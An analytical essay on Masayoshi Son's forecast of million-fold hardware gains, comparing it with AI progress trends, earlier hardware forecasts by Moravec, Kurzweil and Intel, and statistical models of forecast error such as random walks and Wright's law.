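A further problem, raised by Gundlach and colleagues, is that a rate of algorithmic progress such as "six-fold a year" depends on which older model is used for comparison. If developers train ever larger transformers of one modern design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. But the modern design has a constant two-fold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

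### What better chips can explain

AI ability has grown much faster than chips have improved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures models' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

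| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI completes | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Chip price-performance | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

A small improvement in hardware could in principle cause a large one in ability, so the different speeds don't by themselves show that hardware matters little. The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of hardware's effect. Growth of 49% a year in price-performance adds 0.168 × ln(1.49), or 0.067 units of ability a year, which is about 12% of the 0.55 units that the best models gained.

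A second calculation gives nearly the same result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the other 54%. Better chips supply about a quarter of the growth in training compute, so they account for about 14% of the growth in time horizons. Both results are probably too low because they leave out the indirect help that hardware gives to algorithms.

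AI progress can also speed up without faster growth in training compute. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Hardware still contributes, because those AI assistants run on chips.

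Tests may exaggerate how much AI can do in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than METR's tasks and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports part of this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a time horizon of a few hours, while METR measured up to 27 hours on its own tasks. But the agents' success rate had doubled from 23% in March, so ability on real work was also rising quickly.

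### What would happen if compute growth slowed

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the effect of slower growth in compute. Their argument has three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. They take this relationship to be a power law with exponent γ.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. New ideas get harder to find, so algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth in experimental compute.
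3. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + m) × growth of compute

Growth here means the logarithmic rate, so halving the growth of compute makes the time horizon take twice as long to double. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. They projected that AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that 80% success would come seven years later than the simple trend implies. These dates are now outdated because they extrapolate from a time horizon that doubled every seven months.

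If AI budgets stopped growing and only chips improved, compute would grow about a quarter as fast as it does now. By the same formula, the time horizon would double about every 14.5 months instead of every 3.6, assuming compute for experiments has also grown five-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizon did rise roughly as a power of compute, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They had no comparable test of the second step, on which the forecast depends heavily. If research also depends on labour, and AI can supply that labour, progress could continue at a good pace despite slower growth in compute. In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms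 to make up part of the difference.

Tadepalli starts from nearly the opposite assumption. He asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no new chips and no new human researchers, because AI does the research. He finds that this requires two things:

- **AI must take over more kinds of research task.** Otherwise the tasks that only people can do hold everything up.
- **AI must do more research per unit of compute.** Otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

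For each, Tadepalli divides the rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort. For the range of tasks, he also adjusts for how much unfinished tasks hold up the rest. A result above 1 means that each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to double it again. He gets 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is so close to 1 that small errors could change the outcome. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which is what limits progress in Whitfill's model.

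The two models disagree mainly about whether AI research is short of computing power or of researchers. A survey at OpenAI offers a little evidence. It asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When a separate question asked the same about staff, the median was 40%. Losing a given share of compute therefore seems to hurt somewhat more than losing the same share of colleagues, but both matter, which suggests that the right answer is somewhere between the two models.

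### Why "a million times smarter" has no agreed meaning

Chan reports that Son, in his 2019 speech, made the million-fold claim and also predicted that AI could be thousands of times more intelligent than a human genius. Neither number comes with a unit.

The effect of a million times the hardware depends entirely on what one measures. The table assumes that algorithms stay the same.

| Measure | Effect of a million-fold increase in compute |
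|---|---|
| Loss, with an exponent of 0.05 | halves |
| Ability on the scale of Ho and colleagues | rises by 2.3 units, about twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Length of tasks completed | grows about 5,000-fold |
| Copies of one model running at once | a million times as many, if memory keeps up |

The second row is k × ln(1,000,000). At 0.55 units a year, with both compute and algorithms improving, the best models would gain as much in a little over four years. The third row converts ability into time horizon using a formula that Ho and colleagues fitted. The increase ranges from 450-fold to 27,000-fold, depending on the value of k, and calculating it requires extending the trend far beyond any model they tested.

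Ratios on the ability scale mean nothing because its zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, but this doesn't make GPT-5 1.7 times as smart. Adding 100 to every model's ability and every test's difficulty would fit the data equally well, and GPT-5 would then score only 1% more than GPT-4.

Task length has a natural zero, so one can say that an AI's time horizon has grown 5,000-fold. But a person who can finish a ten-hour project isn't ten times as intelligent as one who can manage only an hour's work. And as METR explained in a 2025 paper, an AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable.

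Running a million copies of an AI, or one copy a million times faster, has a clear meaning and could be enormously useful, but it isn't the same as making the AI smarter. Tadepalli finds it implausible, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

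## How have earlier forecasts of this kind fared?

Forecasts of transistor counts have mostly come true, but forecasts of speed and price have often been far too high. Son's 2010 forecast is well behind schedule on most measures. Predictions that Moore's law was about to end have usually been wrong too. AI has advanced faster than chips, and Son has brought his date for superintelligence forward by almost twenty years.

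### Son's 2010 forecast after sixteen years

At a steady rate of growth, Son's forecast implies that computing and memory should have improved about 1,600-fold by 2026 and network speed about 2,800-fold. The size of the shortfall depends on the products compared. Son started from a chip with 3 billion transistors, which matches the largest graphics chips of 2010, so the table compares Nvidia's Tesla C2050 from that year with its Rubin chip from 2026. The last two rows compare the largest iPhone and the fastest common home connection in 2010 and 2025.

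| Measure | 2010 | Latest | Growth | Forecast growth by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 3 billion | 336 billion | 112 | 1,600 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, 32-bit | 1 trillion | 130 trillion | 130 | 1,600 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip, 32-bit then 16-bit | 1 trillion | 4 quadrillion | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Memory on the same chips | 3 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes | 96 | 1,600 |
| Phone storage | 32 gigabytes | 2 terabytes | 64 | 1,600 |
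| Home connection | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second | 10 | 2,800 |

Only the row that switches to shorter numbers is ahead of the forecast. The C2050 had no faster 16-bit mode, so users who need only 16-bit precision have gained that much speed. But new chips cost far more than the C2050, which sold for about $2,500. After inflation, a dollar spent on a Blackwell chip in 2025 bought about 240 times as much computing as a dollar spent on a C2050. Steady growth at the forecast rate would have given 1,000 times as much.

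Son's date for a chip with 30 billion transistors was nearly right, and well within the error of several years that SoftBank had allowed for. Nvidia's largest chip had 21 billion in 2017 and 54 billion in 2020, and steady growth between those years would have passed 30 billion in 2018. AMD sold a server processor with about 40 billion in 2019, spread over nine pieces of silicon.

His forecast went wrong after 2018. Transistor counts have grown by about 34% a year since 2010, almost exactly the rate on his slides for the first eight years. The rate on the slides then rose to 69% a year, which would have put nearly 2 trillion transistors on a chip by 2026. Rubin has a sixth as many, on two large pieces of silicon.

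Son's 2040 figures are still possible in theory, but growth would have to become much faster. From now on, transistor counts would have to rise 92% a year, phone storage 91% and home connection speeds 132%.

### Other dated forecasts

Many people before Son extended a hardware trend by ten years or more. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) to estimate when robots would match people. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts in 1999 and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and his student Chang Soo Kim forecast what disks would be like in 2020, as Zyga reported in *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009). The compilers of the TOP500 list extended the trend for supercomputers.

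| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore: 65,000 components on a chip | 1965 | 1975 | Right | Larger chips, finer lines and better design |
| Moore: doubling every two years | 1975 | from about 1980 | Nearly right: every 2.3 years from 1975 to 2025 | Transistors kept shrinking |
| Moravec: 100 trillion instructions per second for $1,000 | 1998 | 2020s | Right for graphics chips | Parallel chips replaced faster clocks |
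| Kurzweil: 20 quadrillion calculations per second for $4,000 | 1999 | 2019 | 40 to 300 times too high | Growth slowed |
| Kurzweil: 10 quadrillion for $1,000 | 2005 | 2023 | 30 to 120 times too high | He expected growth to speed up |
| Gray: storage 100 times cheaper | 1999 | 2009 | About right | Disks improved quickly until 2010 |
| Intel: 10-gigahertz processors | 2000 | 2005–2010 | Still below 4 gigahertz in 2010 | Heat and leakage |
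| Kryder and Kim: 14-terabyte laptop disk for $40 | 2009 | 2020 | 2 terabytes, for more money | New recording methods came late |
| TOP500 compilers: 1 petaflop/s | 1999 | 2009 | Reached in 2008 | More processors per machine |

The outcomes for Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts are based on the list prices of Nvidia's gaming cards, adjusted for inflation. In each of Kurzweil's ranges, the lower figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the higher one is for 32-bit.

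The supercomputer trend also slowed after the petaflop/s forecast came true. The record speed rose a thousand-fold from 1997 to 2008, so the next thousand-fold gain should have come in 2019, but it came in 2022. At the old pace, the fastest machine of 2026 would do about 80 quintillion FLOP/s, but the actual leader, LineShine, does 2.2 quintillion.

### Why Intel never built a 10-gigahertz processor

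In December 2000 Intel announced an experimental transistor that it planned to use in 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years. These processors were to have more than 400 million transistors (Bekker 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). Six months later Intel expected processors with a billion transistors running at nearly 20 gigahertz by about 2007.

The forecasts of transistor counts were good. Intel sold a processor with 1.7 billion transistors in 2006 and an ordinary desktop chip with 410 million in early 2008. But the 2006 processor ran at 1.6 gigahertz and the 2008 chip at about 3 gigahertz.

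AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* shows why the clock-speed forecast looked reasonable. Intel's previous processor design had started at 150 megahertz in 1995 and was expected to reach 1.3 gigahertz, almost nine times as fast. If the new Pentium 4 improved as much, it would reach 8 to 10 gigahertz by 2005. It reached only 3.8 gigahertz, about two and a half times its starting speed.

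Around the same time, Intel warned that heat and leaking current had become limits on chip design. It presented new transistor materials as the solution, but they were not enough. Intel had also said that 10-gigahertz processors would let computers recognise their owners' faces. Laptops learned to do this around 2015 with processors running below 4 gigahertz, so face recognition did not depend on reaching 10 gigahertz.

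### Why disk forecasts failed after 2010

Gray predicted in 1999 that storage would probably become a hundred times cheaper in ten years. He put the price of disk and tape storage at $10 to $100 per gigabyte. By 2009 the online backup company Backblaze was paying 11.4 cents per gigabyte for disks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Backblaze Expects HDD Storage Costs to Hit One Cent per GB*. Prices had therefore fallen at least about 88-fold.

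Gray's forecast period ended a year before the trend broke. Over twenty years, the same forecast would have failed badly. Another hundred-fold fall would have brought the price to about a tenth of a cent by 2019, but Backblaze was still paying 3 cents in 2017.

Kryder and Kim made their forecast just as the trend was breaking. In 2009 a 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100, and they calculated that at the current pace a laptop drive with two disks would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40, or 0.3 cents per gigabyte. (The Register (2014) gives the forecast as more than 40 terabytes.) In December 2020, $40 bought a 500-gigabyte desktop drive, and the cheapest 2-terabyte drive cost about $50, or 2.5 cents per gigabyte, according to *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*. Below about $40, nearly all of a drive's price is the fixed cost of its parts.

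Disk prices had already begun falling more slowly in 2010, so the main cause of the slowdown can't be the floods in Thailand in October 2011. Those floods destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity for making disks, and prices jumped. To overcome the limits on density, Seagate developed drives that heat each spot with a laser while writing to it. In 2016 it planned to ship them in 2017, but large-scale shipments began only in 2024.

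Kryder and Kim were too pessimistic about flash. They expected it to stop improving before 2020 and therefore not to replace disks. Manufacturers kept improving it by stacking cells in layers, and it replaced disks in most laptops. Kryder and Kim correctly predicted that disks would still be the cheapest storage per terabyte in 2020. Of the 13 newer technologies they compared, they picked two as possible rivals, and neither has replaced disks or flash.

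### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions per second.

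Moravec expected this much computing to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a gaming card that does 105 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s for $1,999, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money. Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, converts Moravec's figure to only about 30 trillion FLOP/s, which a $699 card reached in 2020. Either way, the forecast was excellent for one made more than twenty years ahead.

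Moravec's forecast of 100 trillion instructions per second came true only for graphics chips. An ordinary desktop processor is still more than a hundred times slower than that. By 2009 Moravec thought progress had slowed, and he moved his date to twenty or thirty years later. The revision proved less accurate than the original forecast because he had measured progress by the main processors in home computers, while graphics chips were improving much faster.

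Moravec's forecast for memory failed. He observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he thought the same ratio held for the brain. His $1,000 machine would therefore have 100 terabytes. The 2025 card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. 100 terabytes of disk costs about $1,500, but disks are far too slow to supply the processor with data.

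Kurzweil's 2005 forecast depended on growth speeding up. In Scientific American he wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was now doubling every year. He explained the acceleration with a simple model. Let V be the computing speed a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and better computers help people gain knowledge faster, so

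dW/dt = c × W

which gives ordinary exponential growth. If the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, the constant c becomes a growing quantity, and the growth rate itself rises. Kurzweil fitted a curve of this kind to twentieth-century data:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

Kurzweil's curve reaches 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 in 2023, which he thought was enough to imitate the brain's functions. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which cost about $1,000 in 2005 money, did 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The gap is widening, since the curve rises another ten-fold by 2026.

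Doubling every year was close to the rate Nordhaus measured for 1980–2006. But the model assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, while Bloom and colleagues found that successive doublings of transistor density have taken more and more researchers.

Kurzweil went further in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He said a dollar bought a billion times as much computing as when he was a student some forty years earlier, and that another billion-fold gain would take only 25 years. Annual growth would have to rise from an average of about 68% to 129%. At 129% a year, the gain by 2026 would have been 1.3 million-fold, but the actual gain on gaming cards is roughly a hundred-fold.

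### Predictions that Moore's law was about to end

Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chip progress was nearly over. The smallest details on a chip were approaching three micrometres, not much larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers also worried about heat, random variation between tiny components, and radiation erasing memory cells. Chip makers then switched to light of shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. Moravec says the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but engineers busy perfecting existing methods had barely noticed them.

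The warnings returned in 1996, when magazines and newspapers reported that progress might end within about a decade. They said that factories were about to cost a billion dollars each and that electrons would soon leak through the smallest transistors. Since then, the number of transistors on a leading chip has grown about 38,000-fold, and a new factory costs more than $25 billion.

But the 1996 warnings about heat and leakage were right about clock speeds, which stopped rising for those reasons eight years later. Moravec was right to dismiss the idea that progress would end, but he expected new kinds of switch, such as single-electron transistors, to take over. More than 25 years later, chip makers still use silicon transistors, though in new shapes.

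Moore said in 2015 that he expected his law to end within about ten years. The number of transistors on Nvidia's largest chip rose from 15 billion in 2016 to 336 billion in 2026, doubling about every 2.2 years. Huang declared the law dead in 2022, mainly because the same money no longer bought twice the performance every year and a half. Nvidia's transistor counts have risen four-fold since then, but a factor of two came from joining two pieces of silicon, so the rise is consistent with Huang's complaint about cost.

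### Son's dates for superintelligence

In February 2017 Son predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within three decades (Fortune, 2017). By June 2024 he expected AI 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years (Robson, 2024). He expected artificial general intelligence, which he described as perhaps ten times smarter than people, in three to five years. In June 2026 he said superintelligence would arrive within two years (Quartz, 2026).

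Son's public forecast has moved from 2047 to 2034 and then to 2028. He says his 2024 estimate was deliberately cautious and that he privately expected four years, which would also have meant 2028. His private view may therefore not have changed, but only the dates he gave in public can be checked, and none of them has passed yet.

His reasons have also changed. In 2017 he compared transistors with brain cells, while in 2026 he cited conversations with Altman and OpenAI's engineers, from which he learned that one AI model was designing the next. He expects this to produce models that improve faster than human engineers can follow. An OpenAI spokesperson would not discuss unreleased models, but said an earlier model had helped with its own training and testing.

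The new date of 2028 for superintelligence doesn't follow from the million-fold forecast. Steady growth from 2010 would have made chips about 4,000 times better by 2028, and on most measures they are far behind that pace. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, Son will have been right about AI even though his hardware forecast was too high.

### Has AI progress vindicated the hardware forecasters?

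The forecasters who started from hardware were right to expect great progress in the 2020s, but partly for the wrong reasons.

In the late 1990s, the main opposing view was that AI would achieve little. Gray described general pessimism about the field in 1999, after researchers had promised breakthroughs and failed to deliver them. He thought computers lacked something fundamental and would not pass the Turing test in the next decade. In this test, a judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. But he expected a machine to pass within fifty years, because computers were approaching the power of simple brains.

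In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would have a storage capacity of about a billion bits and would convince the average judge that they were human at least 30% of the time in a five-minute test. Gray found the hardware forecast remarkably accurate and the AI forecast too optimistic. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That was about 25 years later than Turing had predicted, but well before Gray's deadline of 2049.

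Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that call for long interviews. That bet looks good now, but his detailed predictions did badly. When 34 volunteers graded 105 of his 1999 predictions for 2019, they judged only about a quarter true or partly true and half completely false. A few, such as most teaching taking place remotely, came true a year later because of the pandemic.

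Moravec's central claim in *Power and Presence* (1998) was that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. He had good evidence for this. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-written rules when computers were slow, and switched to learning from examples as computers became faster. He also predicted that large computers would train on huge collections of data and that companies would copy the results into many smaller machines, which is how AI companies work today.

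But Moravec wrongly assumed that nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person, so AI would have to wait until the hardware cost about $1,000. Grace objected that a machine able to replace a well-paid worker would be worth about $1 million. Using Moravec's estimate, she calculated that enough hardware to match a brain already cost only $3 an hour in 2015. If hardware had mattered far more than software, AI should already have been replacing workers. Since then, companies have spent far more than $1 million to train a single model, and this spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute.

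Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the missing software to come from studying the brain. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and working models of the brain would follow soon after the data. Researchers developed today's language models with little help from brain scans, by finding methods that learn from text and then giving them much more computing power.

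Two of Kurzweil's errors partly cancelled out. Computing got cheaper more slowly than he forecast, but companies spent far more on AI than a calculation based on $1,000 computers would suggest. Progress since 2020 supports the general view that more computing makes AI more capable, but gives much less support to the method of forecasting AI from the date when a cheap computer matches the brain.

### Do exponential charts make one future look inevitable?

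Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people often treat exponential trends as proof of what will happen, a habit they trace to the American historian Henry Adams. In the early 1900s, Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to a general law of accelerating progress, and concluded that the pace of progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

Kurzweil's version is more sophisticated. He accepts that each technology's progress follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and levels off. But he thinks new technologies will always take over in time to keep overall progress exponential. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his claim that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress.

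Fisher and Severini say that anyone who calls transformative AI certain has to show that machines can be truly intelligent, that very long historical trends are a good guide to the future, and that exponential growth will continue. They don't say that transformative AI is impossible. They also think expert surveys can hide these assumptions, because many of the experts may already have accepted the exponential argument.

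Sceptics' forecasts have failed too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. In the United States it has since passed 90%. Early data fit an S-curve and an exponential almost equally well, so a forecaster has to decide in advance where the growth will stop.

Defenders of hardware forecasting can reply that extending the trend has worked better than ignoring it. Moravec's forecast for the price of computing was off by only a few years, while anyone who planned for chip progress to end after 1996 would have missed most of the growth that made modern AI possible. This is a good argument for using trends, but a trend doesn't guarantee any particular outcome. Intel failed to build a 10-gigahertz processor despite having the money, experience and incentive.

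Belief in a trend can also help keep it going. Moravec notes that the computer industry came to expect doubling every two years, and companies that fell behind lost business. Fisher and Severini see the same pressure in AI, where companies and governments that believe general intelligence is coming race to build it first. Son is one of these believers, and SoftBank's investments in OpenAI help pay for the computing growth he predicts.

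## How far can a thirty-year extrapolation be trusted?

Even if hardware keeps improving for the same reasons as before, a thirty-year forecast of computing per dollar can easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. This estimate comes from a statistical method that researchers have tested on the past costs of dozens of technologies. The true uncertainty is larger, because the method can't predict a physical limit or a new kind of computer.

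### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a gigabyte, then

y this year = y last year + μ + n

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. A drift of −0.46 means that the cost falls by 37% a year, so a dollar buys 58.5% more each year, which compounds to a million-fold improvement in thirty years. The shock, n, is the random part of each year's change, and the yearly noise, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. If K is 0.2, the cost typically ends the year about 20% above or below what the drift alone would give.

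Shocks accumulate because each year's progress starts from the previous year's cost. Suppose a bad year leaves the cost 20% higher than expected. If progress followed a fixed line, the cost would soon return to it, and the bad year wouldn't affect the cost thirty years later. In a random walk, the cost stays 20% higher than it would have been unless later shocks happen to offset the increase.

A forecast made τ years ahead, from m years of data, has two sources of error:

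1. **Future shocks.** The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them have a variance of τK².
2. **A wrong estimate of the drift.** The forecaster averages m past changes, which gives an estimate with a variance of K²/m. Any error in the yearly rate then repeats for τ years, which adds τ²K²/m.

Together these give

variance of the error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out. That is why moving the starting month changed the thirty-year gain in DRAM so much.

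### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, televisions, computer hardware, milk and beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. For each of the remaining 53, they picked a past year, estimated the drift from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast the cost up to twenty years ahead. They repeated this from every possible starting year and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

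The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, which here means that good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Such runs carry the cost further from the trend than independent shocks would. If a share θ of each shock carries over into the next year, then over long periods the variance rises by a factor of about

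(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

A θ of 0.63, which multiplies the variance by 1.9, matched the errors best. Estimates from the individual records average only about 0.25, but most of the records are too short to measure θ well.

Over longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though for forecasts up to eleven years ahead the difference could be due to chance. Few records were long enough to test forecasts of twenty years or more, so a thirty-year forecast goes beyond most of the evidence for the method.

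The method can also exaggerate uncertainty, because some shocks fade. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared two models of renewable-energy costs in different countries. The model that treated each country's costs as a separate random walk overstated the uncertainty. The other, in which each country's costs drift back toward a global average, was about as accurate and gave narrower ranges.

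### The error on the million-fold forecast

With thirty years of data, a thirty-year horizon and K = 0.2, the variance is 0.04 × (30 + 30), or 2.4, so the standard deviation is 1.55 in units of the natural logarithm. One standard deviation is a factor of e^1.55, or about 4.7, either way. If the central forecast is a million-fold, the result has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between 210,000-fold and 4.7 million-fold. Autocorrelation widens the factor to about 8.5.

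Son was therefore right that a shift of several years would be within the margin of error. At a million-fold every thirty years, a factor of 4.7 is 3.4 years of progress, and a factor of 8.5 is 4.6 years.

But K = 0.2 is generous for computer hardware. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise for three kinds of hardware, again with thirty years of data.

| Technology | Drift | K | Central gain in thirty years | One standard deviation | With autocorrelation |
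|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million-fold forecast | −0.46 | 0.20 | 1 million | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 3.3 million | 6.4 | 13 |
| DRAM | −0.45 | 0.38 | 730,000 | 19 | 58 |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | 0.32 | 36 million | 12 | 31 |

For DRAM, the range within one standard deviation, allowing for autocorrelation, is about 13,000-fold to 42 million-fold. Across the 53 technologies, those that improve faster also have noisier costs. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives K = 0.37 for a technology improving at the million-fold rate, nearly twice the value in the first row.

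Using only recent years makes the estimate of the drift much less certain. With K = 0.2 and no autocorrelation, one standard deviation of the error in a thirty-year forecast is a factor of 9 with ten years of data, 18 with five and 38 with three. In Farmer and Lafond's test, longer records gave better forecasts, up to the sixteen years they tried.

A forecaster might still prefer recent data if the causes of progress have changed, as they did for computing when Dennard scaling ended. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reports that 32-bit performance per dollar had been rising ten-fold every four years, but more recently ten-fold every ten to sixteen years. Over thirty years, the old rate gives a gain of about 30 million-fold and the newer one 75-fold to 1,000-fold. With six years of data and K = 0.2, a million-fold gain would be at least 2.6 standard deviations above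 the newer forecast, so it would seem extremely unlikely.

That conclusion would have been too confident. Epoch AI's more recent growth rate for AI chips, which uses a different measure, implies a 160,000-fold improvement over thirty years. Because that rate is based on only three years of data, the one-standard-deviation range runs from about 4,000-fold to 6 million-fold. The choice of years and measure therefore matters more than the year-to-year noise.

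### Wright's law

Son extrapolates in time, as if progress came with the calendar. Under Wright's law, cost depends on experience instead, and falls by a constant fraction each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production is the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying aircraft factories. In symbols,

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

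where a and b are constants for each technology. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate that b is 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore went with a 44% fall in the cost of a transistor and a 38% fall in the cost of DRAM.

In practice, the two forecasting methods give similar results. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with extrapolation in time close behind. Lafond and colleagues then adapted the random-walk method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. The adapted method did only slightly better than extrapolation in time, even though they gave it the actual future production figures.

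The economist Devendra Sahal had explained the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, a cost that depends on it also falls exponentially. For transistors, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.58 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.85 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall of 0.49 in the logarithm of cost, close to the measured 0.50. Cumulative production also grows at an almost steady rate because it smooths out good and bad years.

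The two laws give different forecasts when the growth of production changes, which is why AI demand matters. The amount of computing power that factories sell is spending multiplied by price-performance. If both grow steadily, then in logarithmic rates

growth of price-performance = b × (growth of spending + growth of price-performance)

which rearranges to

growth of price-performance = b / (1 − b) × growth of spending

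To sustain the million-fold rate, spending would have to grow only about 8.5% a year with the value of b for transistors, but 24% a year with the value for DRAM. If spending stopped growing, cumulative production would keep rising, but each doubling would take longer than the last. Exponential progress would then end, which a forecast that only extrapolates in time would miss.

Wright's law therefore makes the million-fold forecast more plausible if AI spending keeps rising, but how much more depends heavily on b. By Epoch AI's figures, the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year and their price-performance 1.49-fold. That implies a b of only 0.33, so spending would have to grow 2.5-fold every year to sustain the million-fold rate, which is impossible for long. This estimate of b is probably too low. It covers only a few years, starts from a very small stock of chips,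 and ignores what manufacturers learned from making other kinds of chips.

It is also unclear how much production lowers costs. Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so falling costs raise production too. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and falling costs is well established but the cause isn't, and they cite technologies that improved greatly before manufacturers made many units. If research drives most of the progress, buying more chips helps mainly by paying for that research.

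### What the error formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the drift never changes, so it gives a technology close to a physical limit the same forecast as one far from any limit. Farmer and Lafond's test included some technologies whose trends broke, so the errors they measured reflect those breaks. But costs fell by 30% or more a year for only five of the 53 technologies: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. For the other 48, costs fell by at most 12% a year, which amounts to less than fifty-fold in thirty years. Most of the technologies therefore had little chance of reaching the kind of limit that a million-fold improvement might meet.

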